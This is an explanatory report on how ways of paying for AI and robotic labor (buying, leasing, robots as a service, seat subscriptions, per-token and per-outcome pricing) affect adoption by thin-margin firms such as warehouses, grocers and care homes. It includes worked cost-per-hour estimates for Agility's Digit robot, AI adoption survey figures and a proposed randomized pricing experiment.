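# How Pricing Models for AI and Robotic Labor Affect Adoption in Low-Margin Sectors

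## Four ways to pay for machine labor, and why thin margins matter

Machine labor is work that AI software or robots do in place of paid workers, such as carrying bins across a warehouse or answering a customer's question about a late parcel. A business that wants machine labor can buy the machine, subscribe to it, pay for the computation it uses, or pay only for finished work. The choice determines how much the business spends before any work gets done, who owns the equipment, and who loses money if the equipment performs poorly. It may also affect diffusion, the spread of a technology across firms, which economists measure by how many firms use the technology and how much of their work it does.

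Pricing matters most in low-margin sectors such as groceries, trucking, restaurants and care homes, where the typical firm keeps only a few cents of profit per dollar of sales. Many of these firms spend heavily on wages, so they have a lot to gain from cheaper labor, but they can't afford to lose much on an experiment.

### Buying, leasing and subscribing

Under a capital purchase, the user pays up front, owns the machine or servers, and keeps any resale value. The purchase price is rarely the only payment. Customers who buy Digit, a humanoid warehouse robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, also pay a deployment fee at the start and a yearly charge for software and maintenance, according to the company's stock-market filing, as reported in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026).

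Under a lease, the older alternative, the user pays a fixed rent, usually for a set term, for a machine that someone else owns. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot terms and conditions of lease* (2023), for example, the four-legged robot stays the company's "sole and exclusive property", and the customer pays a rental fee for the right to use it.

Subscription grew out of leasing. For physical machines it is called robots as a service (RaaS). The customer pays a recurring fee that covers the robot, software, maintenance and support, while the vendor keeps ownership. Agility also offers Digit this way, charging a deployment fee upfront and then a monthly fee that includes the upkeep a customer who bought the robot outright would pay for separately.

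People in the industry use the term RaaS loosely. Biba's *What Is Robotics as a Service (RaaS)?* applies it to any robot that a customer leases or rents on a subscription contract. Industry Today's *Without the Services, RaaS is Just an Operating Lease* reserves it for contracts that include specifying, installing, supporting and removing the machine. The narrower definition is more useful to a buyer because it takes into account who has to fix the robot when it breaks down. Even so, a RaaS contract may charge by the month, by the operating hour or by the piece handled, so a buyer can learn little about the bill from the label alone.

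The software version is the seat subscription, a flat periodic fee per human user. It suited ordinary software because serving one more user cost the vendor almost nothing. But an AI vendor pays for computing every time its model answers, and some customers use the model hundreds of times more than others. To see how vendors have responded, Gupta (2026), in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, coded the public pricing pages of AI companies and cloud platforms in September 2026. Of the 29 AI-company products with a visible pricing model, 16 were flat subscriptions with a cap on use. This suggests that a flat fee no longer guarantees unlimited use, but the count isn't a share of the whole market because it leaves out another 23 products whose makers publish no pricing.

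### Paying by the token or by the result

Under per-token pricing, customers pay for each token an AI model reads or writes. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Customers pay whether or not the task succeeds.

Vendors can bill before or after the work. Gupta compared eight companies that sell direct access to models or the computing to run them. OpenAI and Anthropic required customers to prepay. The other six billed afterwards, and most also charged for units other than tokens, such as processor time. For a firm short of cash, the timing of payment could matter nearly as much as the rate.

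Per-outcome pricing charges only when an agreed result occurs, such as a resolved customer query or a packed order. It is much discussed but still rare. In Gupta's core sample of 52 products from AI companies, one advertised it. The other examples were all customer service software, from a separate group of companies that Gupta had picked for their unusual pricing. Intercom's Fin, for instance, costs $0.99 per resolved conversation, with a minimum of 50 resolutions a month. The customer must pay this minimum commitment even if it stops using the service, so per-outcome pricing can include a small fixed fee.

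| Way of paying | Who owns the asset | Fixed part | Part that varies with use | When cash leaves the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital purchase | Buyer | Purchase price; often a yearly support fee | Power, wear, repairs outside the support plan | Mostly before the machine does any work |
| Lease | Lessor | Rent for the term | Power, and repairs if the lease leaves them to the user | In regular payments over the term |
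| Robots as a service | Vendor | Recurring fee; often a setup charge | Nothing, or a charge per hour or piece | Setup charge at the start, then usually monthly |
| Seat subscription | Vendor | Fee per user | Nothing up to any cap; extra charges beyond it | Each month or year |
| Per token | Vendor | Nothing, or a small minimum | Nearly the whole bill | Before use with prepaid credit, otherwise after |
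| Per outcome | Vendor | Nothing, or a minimum commitment | Nearly the whole bill, in step with results | After the result, apart from any minimum |

Real contracts combine these pricing models. A warehouse might rent a robot by the month and pay separately, per token, for the software that plans the robot's routes.

### How thin the margins are

This report uses two measures of profit. Operating margin is the share of sales left after paying the costs of running the business. Net margin is the share left after also paying interest and tax, so it is normally lower.

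NYU Stern's *Margins by Sector (US)* (2026), which Aswath Damodaran compiles from company accounts, covers nearly 6,000 firms. It is a good guide to grocers and wholesalers but not to restaurants. Its 64 restaurant companies have a net margin of 9.4%, probably because large chains and franchisors dominate the group. Statistics Canada's *Food services and drinking places, annual, 2024* (2026) better represents the ordinary restaurant because it covers the whole trade, including independents. For care homes, the best American figure is in MedPAC's *Skilled nursing facility services* (2026), a chapter in the annual report of the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people.

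| Sector | Margin | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food wholesale, US | 1.2% | Net, January 2026 data | NYU Stern |
| Grocery and food retail, US | 1.3% | Net, January 2026 data | NYU Stern |
| Nursing homes, US | 2.1% | Total margin, all payers, 2024 | MedPAC |
| Farming, US | 3.9% | Net, January 2026 data | NYU Stern |
| Restaurants and bars, Canada | 4.1% | Operating, 2024 | Statistics Canada |
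| All sectors, US | 9.7% | Net, January 2026 data | NYU Stern |

Averages like these come from big listed firms, so they can badly overstate what a small operator has to spend. The 26 trucking companies in the NYU Stern data have an operating margin of 6.9%. But the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI, 2026) surveyed carriers' costs for 2025 and found operating margins below 1% for truckload and refrigerated haulage, and an average loss of 0.5% for flatbed carriers. Only fleets with more than 1,000 trucks, and carriers that combine several customers' freight in one truck, had healthy margins.

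MedPAC warns that the nursing home figure may instead understate profits, because many owners split a home into one company that runs it and another that holds the building, and can shift earnings between them. The margin is also unstable, and was 0.4% just a year earlier. A home has little room to raise its prices if a machine costs more than planned, because Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, pays for 64% of the days of care in the median American facility.

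### An example warehouse

A hypothetical contract warehouse, which stores and packs goods for other companies, has $10 million in yearly sales and a 4% margin, so it earns $400,000 a year. It runs one shift a day.

If a machine saves the warehouse 1% of sales, after the cost of the machine itself, profit rises by $100,000, or a quarter. If a failed deployment costs it $200,000, it loses half the year's profit. In both cases, the percentage change in profit is the gain or loss, as a share of sales, divided by the margin. A firm with the same sales and the 9.7% margin of the American market as a whole would earn $970,000. The same saving would raise its profit by about 10%, and the same loss would reduce it by about a fifth.

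Wages and benefits make up 33.6% of the expenses of Canadian restaurants and bars, according to Statistics Canada, or about 32% of their sales. Cutting that wage bill by about 3%, net of what the machines cost, would therefore save about 1% of sales.

A 4% margin is, if anything, high for this trade. GXO (2026), which calls itself the largest company devoted purely to contract logistics, reported 2025 operating income of $245 million on revenue of $13.2 billion, a margin of 1.9%. After interest and tax, 0.3% was left. At GXO's operating margin, the example warehouse would earn about $186,000, and the $200,000 failure would leave it with a loss for the year.

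A thin margin makes a failed deployment harder to survive, but it doesn't change the odds. Suppose a deployment either gains the warehouse $100,000 or loses it $200,000. At any margin, it breaks even on average when the chance of success is two in three. A firm with $970,000 in profit can take the loss, learn from it and try again. The example warehouse can perhaps afford one such failure a year, and a second might worry its bank. A manager who turns down a bet with good average odds may therefore be acting sensibly.

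### Three obstacles that pricing can ease

The simplest obstacle is lack of cash. Buying a Digit costs about $200,000, half a year's profit for the example warehouse, and payment is due before the robot has packed anything. Profit is an imperfect guide to how much cash a firm has. GXO's operations brought in $434 million in cash in a year when its net income was $36 million, largely because accountants deduct wear on existing equipment from profit, although it uses no cash that year. But GXO has to spend much of that cash replacing worn-out equipment, so not all of it is available for experiments.

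Monthly fees help with this directly. *Making Sense of the Robotized Pandemic Response* (2020), a comparison of robot deployments during the Covid-19 pandemic, described fixed monthly fees for cleaning, delivery and telepresence robots and suggested that they would particularly suit businesses short of capital. This is a reasonable inference from how the contracts work, but it is weaker evidence than a count of firms that adopted a robot because they could pay monthly.

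When an hour of machine work costs more than an hour of the worker's time, the problem is harder to fix, because spreading out the payments doesn't remove the loss. A different pricing structure helps only if it lowers the cost or shifts part of it to someone else. A vendor may be able to borrow more cheaply than a small warehouse can, or keep a robot busy by moving it between customers with different peak seasons. It may also sell below cost to win business, but only for as long as its investors allow.

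This obstacle depends heavily on utilization, the share of available hours in which a machine does useful work. Under a flat monthly fee, the example warehouse would pay for a robot that stands idle for two of the day's three shifts. Paying per hour of use or per piece would avoid charges for the idle shifts, but a vendor who expects them will set a higher rate.

Easing the cash problem can also raise the running cost. Crowe reports that Agility estimates a Digit on subscription brings in about a third more revenue over five years than one it sells. The customer pays all of that difference, partly for the vendor's capital and partly for the risk the vendor takes on.

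Customers also worry about failure risk, which is the chance that a deployment does not do the agreed work at the expected cost, together with the resulting loss. A buyer whose robot fails can recover only its resale value. A subscriber can stop paying once any minimum commitment runs out. A customer who pays per outcome owes little or nothing for results that never came, but it has still spent staff time on setup and its own customers may have received their orders late, losses that no vendor's price list covers.

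Per-token pricing does little to ease this fear, because buyers also pay for failed attempts and can't easily predict the bill. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) measured the tokens that AI agents (programs that work through a task in many steps) used on coding jobs, and found that consumption varied widely and was hard to predict. Even simple problems could use up large budgets. The paper concludes that charging by consumption will probably stay the most practical option for vendors until they can estimate costs in advance. That leaves the customer to carry the uncertainty about cost. Warehouse software may well be more predictable than a coding agent, but a buyer would want to see that in a trial.

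### Moral hazard

A pricing structure that moves risk from one party to the other also changes how each behaves. Economists use the term moral hazard for the temptation to take less care, or to run up costs, when someone else bears the consequences. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) illustrates it with a school group project in which everyone gets the same grade and the teacher can't see who did the work. Some students slack off because they save all of their own effort and bear only part of the damage to the grade.

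A vendor of machine labor can be in a similar position, because the customer sees the result and the bill but seldom the effort. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that per-token pricing can reward wordiness, since every extra word earns the vendor money. Under a flat subscription, the fee is the same whatever the quality, so the vendor gains by using a cheaper model. They favor payment by results, because a vendor that skimps then loses income. But someone has to check the results, and they acknowledge that evaluating an AI system's work is often noisy and costly. That may be why Gupta found outcome pricing only in customer service, where both sides can see whether a query was resolved.

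The pricing model can also change how the customer behaves. If the example warehouse owns its robot, it pays for every repair. If it rents the robot with repairs included, a supervisor has less reason to stop people from overloading it. If the warehouse pays per packed order, the vendor loses income whenever the robot waits for stock that warehouse staff shelved in the wrong place. A vendor who foresees these problems will raise the price, require a minimum commitment, or add contract terms on how the customer must run the floor.

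## Working out the cost of an hour or a task

Vendors quote prices per machine, per month or per token, while workers earn their wages by the hour. To compare a robot with a worker, a manager has to put both in the same unit. The most useful unit is the cost of getting as much work out of the robot as one worker does in an hour:

> Cost per worker-hour = yearly cost of machine, service and supervision ÷ (hours worked in the year × output relative to a worker)

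The machine's yearly cost is either a year's rent or the purchase price and setup charge spread over the years the machine lasts. Service covers maintenance, software and power. Supervision is the pay of the staff who watch the robot and step in when it gets stuck. Hours worked include only useful work, not time spent waiting for stock. Relative output is the robot's pace divided by a worker's, so a robot that moves 30 boxes an hour has a relative output of 0.5 if a worker moves 60.

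Most of a robot's yearly cost is fixed, so halving its hours or its relative output raises the cost per unit of work about as much as doubling its price would.

### Digit, bought and rented

Agility Robotics disclosed an unusually full set of prices in September 2026, in the S-4 it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before merging with a listed shell company. The prices are for Digit v5, the next version of its robot, and are based on each robot lasting five years. Crowe reports the prices and five-year totals, and the other figures here are calculated from those.

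| | Buying | Renting |
|---|---|---|
| Payment at the start | $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment | $25,000 for deployment |
| Payments after that | $36,000 a year | $8,500 a month |
| Total over five years | $400,000 | $535,000 |
| Average per year | $80,000 | $107,000 |
| Cost per hour on one shift (2,000 hours a year) | $40 | $53.50 |
| Cost per hour on two shifts (4,000 hours) | $20 | $26.75 |
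| Cost per hour at 20 hours every day (7,300 hours) | $11 | $14.70 |
| Hours a year needed to match a $30 worker | About 2,700 | About 3,600 |

The hourly costs are a best case because they assume Digit works as fast as a person and needs no supervision from the customer's staff.

The last row uses Agility's own benchmark of about $30 an hour for a warehouse worker, including the employer's costs on top of wages. Dividing the yearly cost by $30 gives the number of hours at which robot and worker cost the same. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) gives the same break-even of about 2,700 hours for a buyer.

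A site with one shift would lose money whether it bought or rented the robot. In the example warehouse, which makes a profit of $400,000 a year, a Digit that replaced 2,000 hours of a worker's time would save $60,000 in labor costs but cost $80,000 a year to own or $107,000 to rent. Renting lowers the upfront payment by $195,000 but raises the yearly loss from $20,000 to $47,000, almost 12% of the warehouse's profit. Adding a second shift for a three-month peak season would bring the total to 2,500 hours, still too few to cover even the cost of owning.

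Agility has an interest in a high benchmark for labor costs. In *Agility Robotics*, an investor's analysis of the filing, Sankar (2026) started from the official median wage for people who move materials by hand, $18.38 an hour in May 2025, and added payroll taxes and benefits, or a staffing agency's markup, to reach between $24 and $28. At $24, the break-even rises to about 3,300 hours for a buyer and to about 4,500 hours, more than two full shifts, for a renter. An employer should use its own labor cost, because a difference of a few dollars an hour can determine whether the robot breaks even.

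The prices are illustrative too, and Agility warns that real contracts may differ. Sankar found two deals in the filing with similar prices. In the first, one of Agility's investors ordered five robots of an earlier version at $210,000 each. The second is a $300 million order for 1,000 robots on a three-year rental, or about $100,000 per robot per year. The customer in the second deal also receives warrants, which are rights to buy Agility's shares, so it effectively pays somewhat less.

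The assumed five-year life matters most to a buyer. After three years a buyer would have paid $328,000 and a renter $331,000, so buying saves much only if the robot keeps working into a fourth year (ignoring resale value and interest). Sankar doubts it will. In 2025 Agility wrote $2.8 million off the value of its equipment, mostly deployed robots, and Sankar interprets this as older machines leaving service early. That is a guess, because the filing doesn't specify what Agility wrote off. A buyer could still reasonably ask for a warranty that covers the full life the vendor assumes.

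### When the robot is slower than a worker

JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker, according to Minevich. At that relative output of 0.5, a Digit on one shift would cost $80 per worker-hour to own and $107 to rent. The break-even would also double, to about 5,300 hours a year for a buyer and 7,100 for a renter, or nearly 20 hours a day, every day of the year.

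The same formula gives the slowest pace a site can accept. On two full shifts, a Digit the site owns must produce at least 67% of a worker's output to match labor at $30 an hour, and a rented one must produce at least 89%.

There is little public evidence on how fast Digit works. At a GXO warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, it lifts totes (plastic bins) off mobile robots and places them on conveyors. It has moved more than 100,000 of them, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 钛媒体, averages 100,000 totes over the roughly 17 months to November 2025 and gets 196 a day. An experienced worker moves dozens an hour.

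The article then estimates how slow work would affect the cost per tote. It starts from a rent of about $14 an hour for Digit, or 46% of a $30.50 labor benchmark. At a fifth of a worker's output, Digit would cost 2.3 times as much per tote as the worker. At a fifteenth, it would cost 6.9 times as much.

Those fractions are assumptions, and they fit badly with the $14 figure, which depends on the robot working 20 hours a day. Working those hours, it would have moved only about ten totes an hour. Digit probably worked far fewer hours. If so, $14 is too low and the fractions may underrate the robot. A daily count doesn't show whether a robot is slow or spends most of its time waiting. A buyer needs to know how many totes the robot moves per working hour, ideally from a trial in the buyer's own building.

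### Why published estimates run from $2 to more than $35

Minevich compares three estimates: $2 an hour from the consultancy Roland Berger, $10 to $12 from JPMorgan, and more than $35 from reports on early industrial deployments. The estimates cover different costs, and not all of them are for the present.

The $2 an hour is a forecast, which Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026) gives alongside a price of $20,000 to $30,000 for advanced robots in 2035. The accompanying press release, *Labor for 2 dollars per hour* (2026), describes the figure as "running costs" that robots could reach "in the future". Minevich explains that it covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance, but not the machine itself.

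But leaving out the cost of the machine explains only a little of the gap. A $25,000 robot that lasted five years would add only $2.50 an hour on one shift. Agility charges eight times that price for its robot today, and its $36,000 service plan alone adds $18 an hour on one shift. A firm that budgets $2 an hour now is counting on prices that may be nine years away. It is also counting on more durable parts, since Roland Berger reports that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in volume use.

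Minevich doesn't explain how JPMorgan got to $10 to $12, but gives an example with a similar result. A $90,000 robot that works 2,000 hours a year for five years costs $9 an hour, and maintenance and other expenses might bring the total to $12. At 1,000 hours a year, the hardware alone costs $18 an hour.

If JPMorgan's range doesn't already account for needing two robots per worker, the cost per worker-hour is $20 to $24. That would fit the bank's more recent view, reported in Automotive Business' *EUA podem produzir 400 mil robôs humanoides até 2030* (2026), that humanoids now cost about as much as human labor. The bank also expects each customer that runs several shifts to save about $100,000 a year. A rented Digit would have to work 6,900 hours a year at a worker's pace to save that much by itself, so a customer would probably need several robots.

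The estimates above $35 come closest to what an early customer should expect. Minevich attributes the high figures to robots that stand idle for much of the day and need a lot of human supervision. Idle hours alone bring the cost of a Digit bought for a one-shift site to $40.

Other forecasts fall in between and depend on the same assumptions. William Blair's *The sub 10 dollar hourly wage* puts the cost below $10 an hour by the early 2030s if mass production cuts the price of a robot from about $100,000 to between $20,000 and $30,000. EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output* forecasts less than $5 an hour by around 2030 for industrial sites that keep their robots busy, but warns against treating an hour of robot time as equal to an hour of human labor.

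That warning matters because the cost per worker-hour depends on how many people a robot can replace. Morgan Stanley assumed that one robot costing $5 an hour could do the work of two people, according to OODA Loop's *1 humanoid robot at $5/hour can do the work of 2 humans*. That comes to $2.50 per worker-hour. If it takes two robots to match one person, as JPMorgan estimates, the cost at the same hourly rate is $10 per worker-hour, four times as much.

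### Signs of a bad estimate

Estimates below about $15 an hour for a robot at today's prices often assume that it works around the clock, but few sites have that much work. Sankar notes that Agility can't control a customer's shifts or seasons, and that a robot able to work 20 hours a day may end up in a building that runs one shift in February. Robots also have little track record of working such long hours. Crowe reports that Agility's whole fleet has logged more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites, which is about what nine robots would log in a year at 20 hours a day. The safest figure for hours comes from the site's own records for a full year, including the slow months.

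Many estimates also leave out the cost of supervision. Even high-end humanoids frequently need someone to intervene when conditions change, according to J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *Robotics*. If a worker who costs $30 an hour spends six minutes of every robot hour fixing problems, each hour of robot work saves $27 instead of $30. The break-even for Digit then rises to about 3,000 hours a year for a buyer and 4,000 for a renter.

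The cost of integration, the work of fitting the robot into the site, is easy to miss because the vendor bills for only part of it. Agility's price list includes a deployment fee, but the customer may also have to move shelving, connect its stock software and retrain staff. Minevich argues that a robot that needs an engineer whenever its surroundings change is "an ongoing integration project". This is a concern for a contract warehouse, which may rearrange its floor each time it wins or loses a client. If the example warehouse had to pay the $20,000 deployment fee every year, a Digit it owned would cost $48 an hour on one shift and would have to work 3,200 hours a year to break even.

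### The cost of a finished task

Idle time matters much less for software that charges per token, because a model that isn't working costs nothing. The success rate matters more:

> Cost per finished task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate + cost of repairing failures

Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate spreads the cost of failed attempts over the successful ones. At a success rate of 80%, the business pays for 1.25 attempts per finished task. It also has to repair one failure for every four successes, which adds a quarter of the cost of a repair to each finished task.

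Suppose the example warehouse uses an AI agent to answer customers' questions about late parcels. Each attempt costs 10 cents on average (token use varies a lot, so a single attempt is a poor guide), and 80% of attempts succeed. After each failure, a worker who costs $30 an hour spends four minutes, or $2, fixing the problem before the agent tries again. A finished task therefore takes an average of 1.25 attempts, which cost 12.5 cents, and 0.25 repairs, which cost 50 cents, for a total of 62.5 cents.

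Raising the success rate to 90% would save 29 cents, while halving the price of tokens would save only about 6 cents, so the warehouse should be willing to pay more for a better model.

A worker may also have to check the answers, just as one might supervise a robot. If each check takes 30 seconds, every attempt costs another 25 cents and the total rises to 94 cents.

The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. When the agent fails because a question is hard, it will probably fail again, so it makes more sense to hand the question to a worker than to retry. The cost per question is then the cost of one attempt plus the worker's cost multiplied by the failure rate. If the worker takes four minutes to answer, the average cost is 50 cents per question, compared with $2 for having the worker answer every question. With these figures, the agent would save money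 at any success rate above 5%.

That holds only if failures do no harm. Suppose each failure also costs the warehouse $10, perhaps because the agent refunds a parcel that wasn't lost. The agent would then have to succeed about 84% of the time to break even. At 80%, it would cost $2.50 a question, more than having the worker answer every question.

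## Finding what holds adoption back

A new pricing model can help a business that lacks cash, faces high running costs or fears failure, but not one with no suitable work for the machine. A vendor sees the same refusal in every case, but can identify the obstacle by asking what would change the business's mind.

| Obstacle | Sign | What pricing can do |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of cash | The firm would adopt if a bank lent it the money at a normal rate | Spread out the payments |
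| Fear of failure | The firm would refuse the loan alone, but accept it with a guarantee that the machine will work as promised | Let the customer cancel, or charge only for results |
| Running cost | The firm would refuse the loan even with the guarantee | Help only if it lowers the cost or shifts part of it to someone else |
| Poor fit | The firm would refuse the machine if it were free | Nothing |

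The example warehouse has a running-cost problem because, with only one shift, a Digit would cost more than the labor it saved. A loan would only finance that loss. With two full shifts, the robot would save $120,000 of labor a year. If a bank lent the warehouse the full $220,000 for the robot and its deployment at 8% over five years, repayments and the service plan would come to about $91,000 a year. That would leave an annual gain of $29,000, provided the robot kept up with a worker for all five years. If the warehouse would accept those terms but can't raise $220,000 itself, a lack of cash is holding adoption back.

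Renting the same robot would gain a warehouse only $13,000 a year. A warehouse that could get the loan but rented anyway would give up $16,000 a year, most likely for the right to return the robot, which suggests it fears the robot won't work out.

Even when the robot is offered free, installing it costs money. If the firm would accept the offer only if the vendor also paid for installation, the obstacle is integration. A firm may not do what it says it would in a hypothetical case, so it also helps to look at what it has done. A warehouse that bought forklifts on credit last year can probably borrow for a robot too.

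### Who uses AI and robots

About one business in five uses AI in the United States, Canada and the European Union, though the surveys ask different questions. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the American survey asked about AI in producing goods or services until November 2025, and now asks about its use in "any business function" in the past two weeks. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) covers AI used in producing goods or delivering services over 12 months. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use at least one AI technology on a list. AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026) reports Eurostat's results by firm size, and data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence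 in Europe* reports them by sector.

| Survey | Period | All firms | Small firms | Large firms | Low-margin sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US (U.S. Census Bureau) | Two weeks to May 3, 2026 | 19.8% | Under 20% (up to 4 employees) | 37% (250 or more) | Retail, about 14% |
| Canada (Statistics Canada) | 12 months before April–May 2026 | 19.2% | 19.9% (1 to 4) | 27.8% (100 or more) | Farming, forestry and fishing, 4.5%; wholesale, 7.9% |
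| EU (AI World, data.europa.eu) | 2025 | 20% | 17% (10 to 49) | 55% (250 or more) | Transport, accommodation and food, generally below 12% |

Newer figures show the same gap between small and large firms. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charts the American survey up to August 9, 2026, when about a fifth of the smallest firms used AI, compared with more than a third of the largest. In Germany, 33% of firms with 10 to 49 employees and 73% of those with 250 or more used AI in 2026, according to Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class*.

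Some low-margin sectors are catching up. Across the countries with data, AI use in accommodation and food services grew by 62.5% in 2025, compared with 42.4% for all firms (OECD, 2026), though growth that fast is easier from a low base.

The reported level of AI adoption depends heavily on who answers and what counts as use. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, cites a survey of senior executives in which about 78% of American firms reported using AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, report that only about 10% of the businesses sampled for the official American survey's special questions on AI responded. That survey also leaves out farms.

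Most of this AI use doesn't replace a worker. A restaurant whose owner drafts menus with a chatbot counts as a user. Smith reports in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* that 19% of the state's businesses use AI and 10% of those use it to replace tasks, which is about 2% of all businesses in the state. North Carolina's results closely follow the national ones. Nationally, Bonney and colleagues found that AI-using firms were least likely to apply it in distribution, production and sourcing, where warehouses and farms do most of their work.

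Robots are even rarer, and the figures are older. *The Robots Nobody Bought*, a blog post by The Body Problem on the Census Bureau's 2023 business survey, reports that 1.3% of American firms use robots. In the EU, the share fell from 6.7% in 2018 to 6.3% in 2022, according to the research agency Eurofound. Installations still rose because firms that already had robots bought more.

### "Not applicable" and "too expensive"

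Businesses that don't use AI are more likely to say it doesn't suit their work than to cite its cost. In a Census Bureau survey that allowed several reasons, 63% of North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI said it wasn't applicable to them, and 7% cited cost. In Canada, 40% of businesses called AI irrelevant and 10.6% named cost as a barrier. The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce*, a survey of more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in seven countries in late 2024, found that 57% of those not using generative AI considered it unsuitable for their work.

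Eurostat's 2025 results appear to show the reverse, but they cover only the non-users that had considered AI. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* (AI Council at BCCI) explains that these were just 11.1% of the firms surveyed. Of this group, 18% called AI useless, 38% found it too expensive and 70% lacked the expertise, so about 4% of all firms gave cost as a reason. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) infers that most medium-sized and large firms see AI's value because only about 2% call it useless. This is an odd conclusion, since firms that never considered AI didn't give a reason either way.

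The surveys suggest that cost matters more as a firm gets closer to adopting AI. Only 7% of North Carolina firms with no plans to adopt it cite cost as a problem, compared with 38% of European firms that considered AI but held back. In Canada, concern about cost is most common in information and cultural industries (23.6%), the sector that uses AI most. A 2026 OECD survey of small and medium-sized firms found that 61% already used an AI-enabled application. EntNerd's *OECD Study* lists maintenance costs (39%), a lack of time for training (38%) and hardware costs (37%) among the obstacles recorded in that survey. The surveys differ in their questions and in the firms they cover, so the pattern is only suggestive.

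"Not applicable" can also hide a judgment about price. That answer might come from a roofer who has no use for a chatbot, an owner who has never looked into AI, or the manager of a one-shift warehouse who knows that a $200,000 robot would never pay for itself. "Too expensive" is just as vague, since it could mean that the firm lacks the cash, that each hour costs too much, or that the risk isn't worth taking. Researchers would learn much more by asking non-users whether they would take the machine for free, and then whether they would take it with a loan.

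### The case that pricing is secondary

AI chatbots are the best evidence that the way of paying isn't the main obstacle to adoption. Anyone can open a free account in minutes, and many paid plans run from month to month, so a business has no machine to finance and little to lose. Yet about four in five businesses still report no AI use. The argument is weaker for robots, because they can do physical work that chatbots can't, such as unloading trucks. A firm that ignores chatbots might still want a robot.

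Staff skills seem to matter more than money. Among European firms that considered AI and didn't adopt it, a lack of expertise held back 71% of small firms and 65% of large ones, according to AI World. Large firms can usually borrow and hire more easily, so a shortage of cash is unlikely to explain why so many of them lack expertise. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, a multi-country study of firms, also links adoption to education, computing skills and how digital a firm already is. It finds that large firms' lead in adoption doesn't come from the sectors they work in.

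New technology also has to fit what is already on the site. Markeviciute reports that 6.4% of medium-sized European firms cite incompatible equipment, software or systems, slightly more than the 5.7% that cite cost. For robots, the building's layout matters too. Digit's job at the GXO warehouse in Georgia depends on mobile robots and conveyors. A warehouse where people push carts between shelves would have to install both before Digit could do the same job, and spreading out the payments for Digit wouldn't cover that expense.

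Where wages are low, a robot has to work much longer to pay for itself. At $15 an hour, a Digit must work about 5,300 hours a year to break even if bought and 7,100 if rented. Wages seem to influence whether firms use robots. In Spain, 37% of firms with robots gave high labor costs as a reason, according to the national statistics institute, INE.

Small sites have a further disadvantage, because much of the integration work costs the same for one robot as for ten. Suppose a site spends $50,000 on moving shelves and connecting its stock software. Over five years of single shifts, that adds $5 to each hour of work from one robot, or 50 cents an hour if the cost is spread over ten robots. Among Spanish firms that use robots, those with 10 to 49 employees have about three each, while those with 250 or more have about 31.

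A small site may also struggle to turn saved hours into saved wages. If a robot does half of one person's job, the site still needs someone for the other half. *Census Bureau's 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption* (2025) reports that U.S. businesses that adopted AI, robots or other new technology most often saw no overall change in their number of workers between 2020 and 2022. Some may have grown instead of cutting jobs, but a low-margin firm counting on a smaller wage bill should check which jobs would go.

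### What a vendor can bundle into the fee

Vendors can answer part of this argument by surveying the site, installing the robot, connecting the software and training the staff themselves, then recovering the cost through the monthly fee. The customer then doesn't need an engineer, and the vendor loses money if the installation overruns. A vendor that has fitted out 50 warehouses should also do the work faster than a warehouse manager doing it for the first time.

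Small firms could benefit most, because they seldom get this help separately. Among Canadian businesses that use AI, 10.7% of those with one to four employees used outside consultants or vendors, compared with 30.2% of those with 100 or more. Some of the smaller firms may not have needed help, since a chatbot takes little setup.

The customer still pays for this. If the vendor recovers that $50,000 over a three-year rental of one Digit, the fee rises by about $1,400 a month, or 16%, before any charge for risk. A customer who left after a year would have repaid only a third of it, so the vendor will want a long minimum commitment. That commitment brings back some of the fear of failure that renting was supposed to remove, especially for contract warehouses, whose own clients may leave before the three years are up.

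Bundling lets a site that lacks skills pay a higher running cost instead, which is worthwhile if the site has enough work. It can't raise local wages or add a second shift. Pricing is probably secondary for most businesses today because they see no use for the technology. The contract could still determine whether a site with suitable work adopts it, but the surveys don't show how many such sites there are.

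### How to test whether pricing causes adoption

The adoption figures above don't include how firms paid. Even a survey that included this, such as one of robot subscribers, couldn't show that pricing caused adoption, because firms choose their contracts. Suppose 80% of warehouses that bought a robot still use it after two years, but only 50% of those that rented do. This gap could appear even if renting had no effect, because warehouses with steady work may prefer to buy, while those with doubts may rent so that they can get out. Vendors also affect who rents, for example by refusing rentals to firms with poor credit.

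A vendor could separate the effect of the contract from these choices by offering different contracts, at random, for the same machine. It would first recruit firms whose work suits the machine, and give all of them the same installation and support. Each firm would then receive one offer:

| Offer | Compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full price, paid up front | (baseline) | |
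| Full price, with a loan at a normal rate | Payment up front | Lack of cash |
| The same loan, plus the right to return the machine and owe nothing more | The loan alone | Fear of failure |
| Half price, with a loan at the same rate | The loan at full price | Running cost |

Because the offers are assigned at random, the groups should be alike in everything else, including how steady their work is. The comparison has to include every firm that received an offer. Including only those that accepted would bring back the original problem, since an easy exit attracts more customers who have doubts. For the same reason, the vendor should measure success by the number of machines still in use after a year and the hours of useful work they do, rather than by signed contracts.

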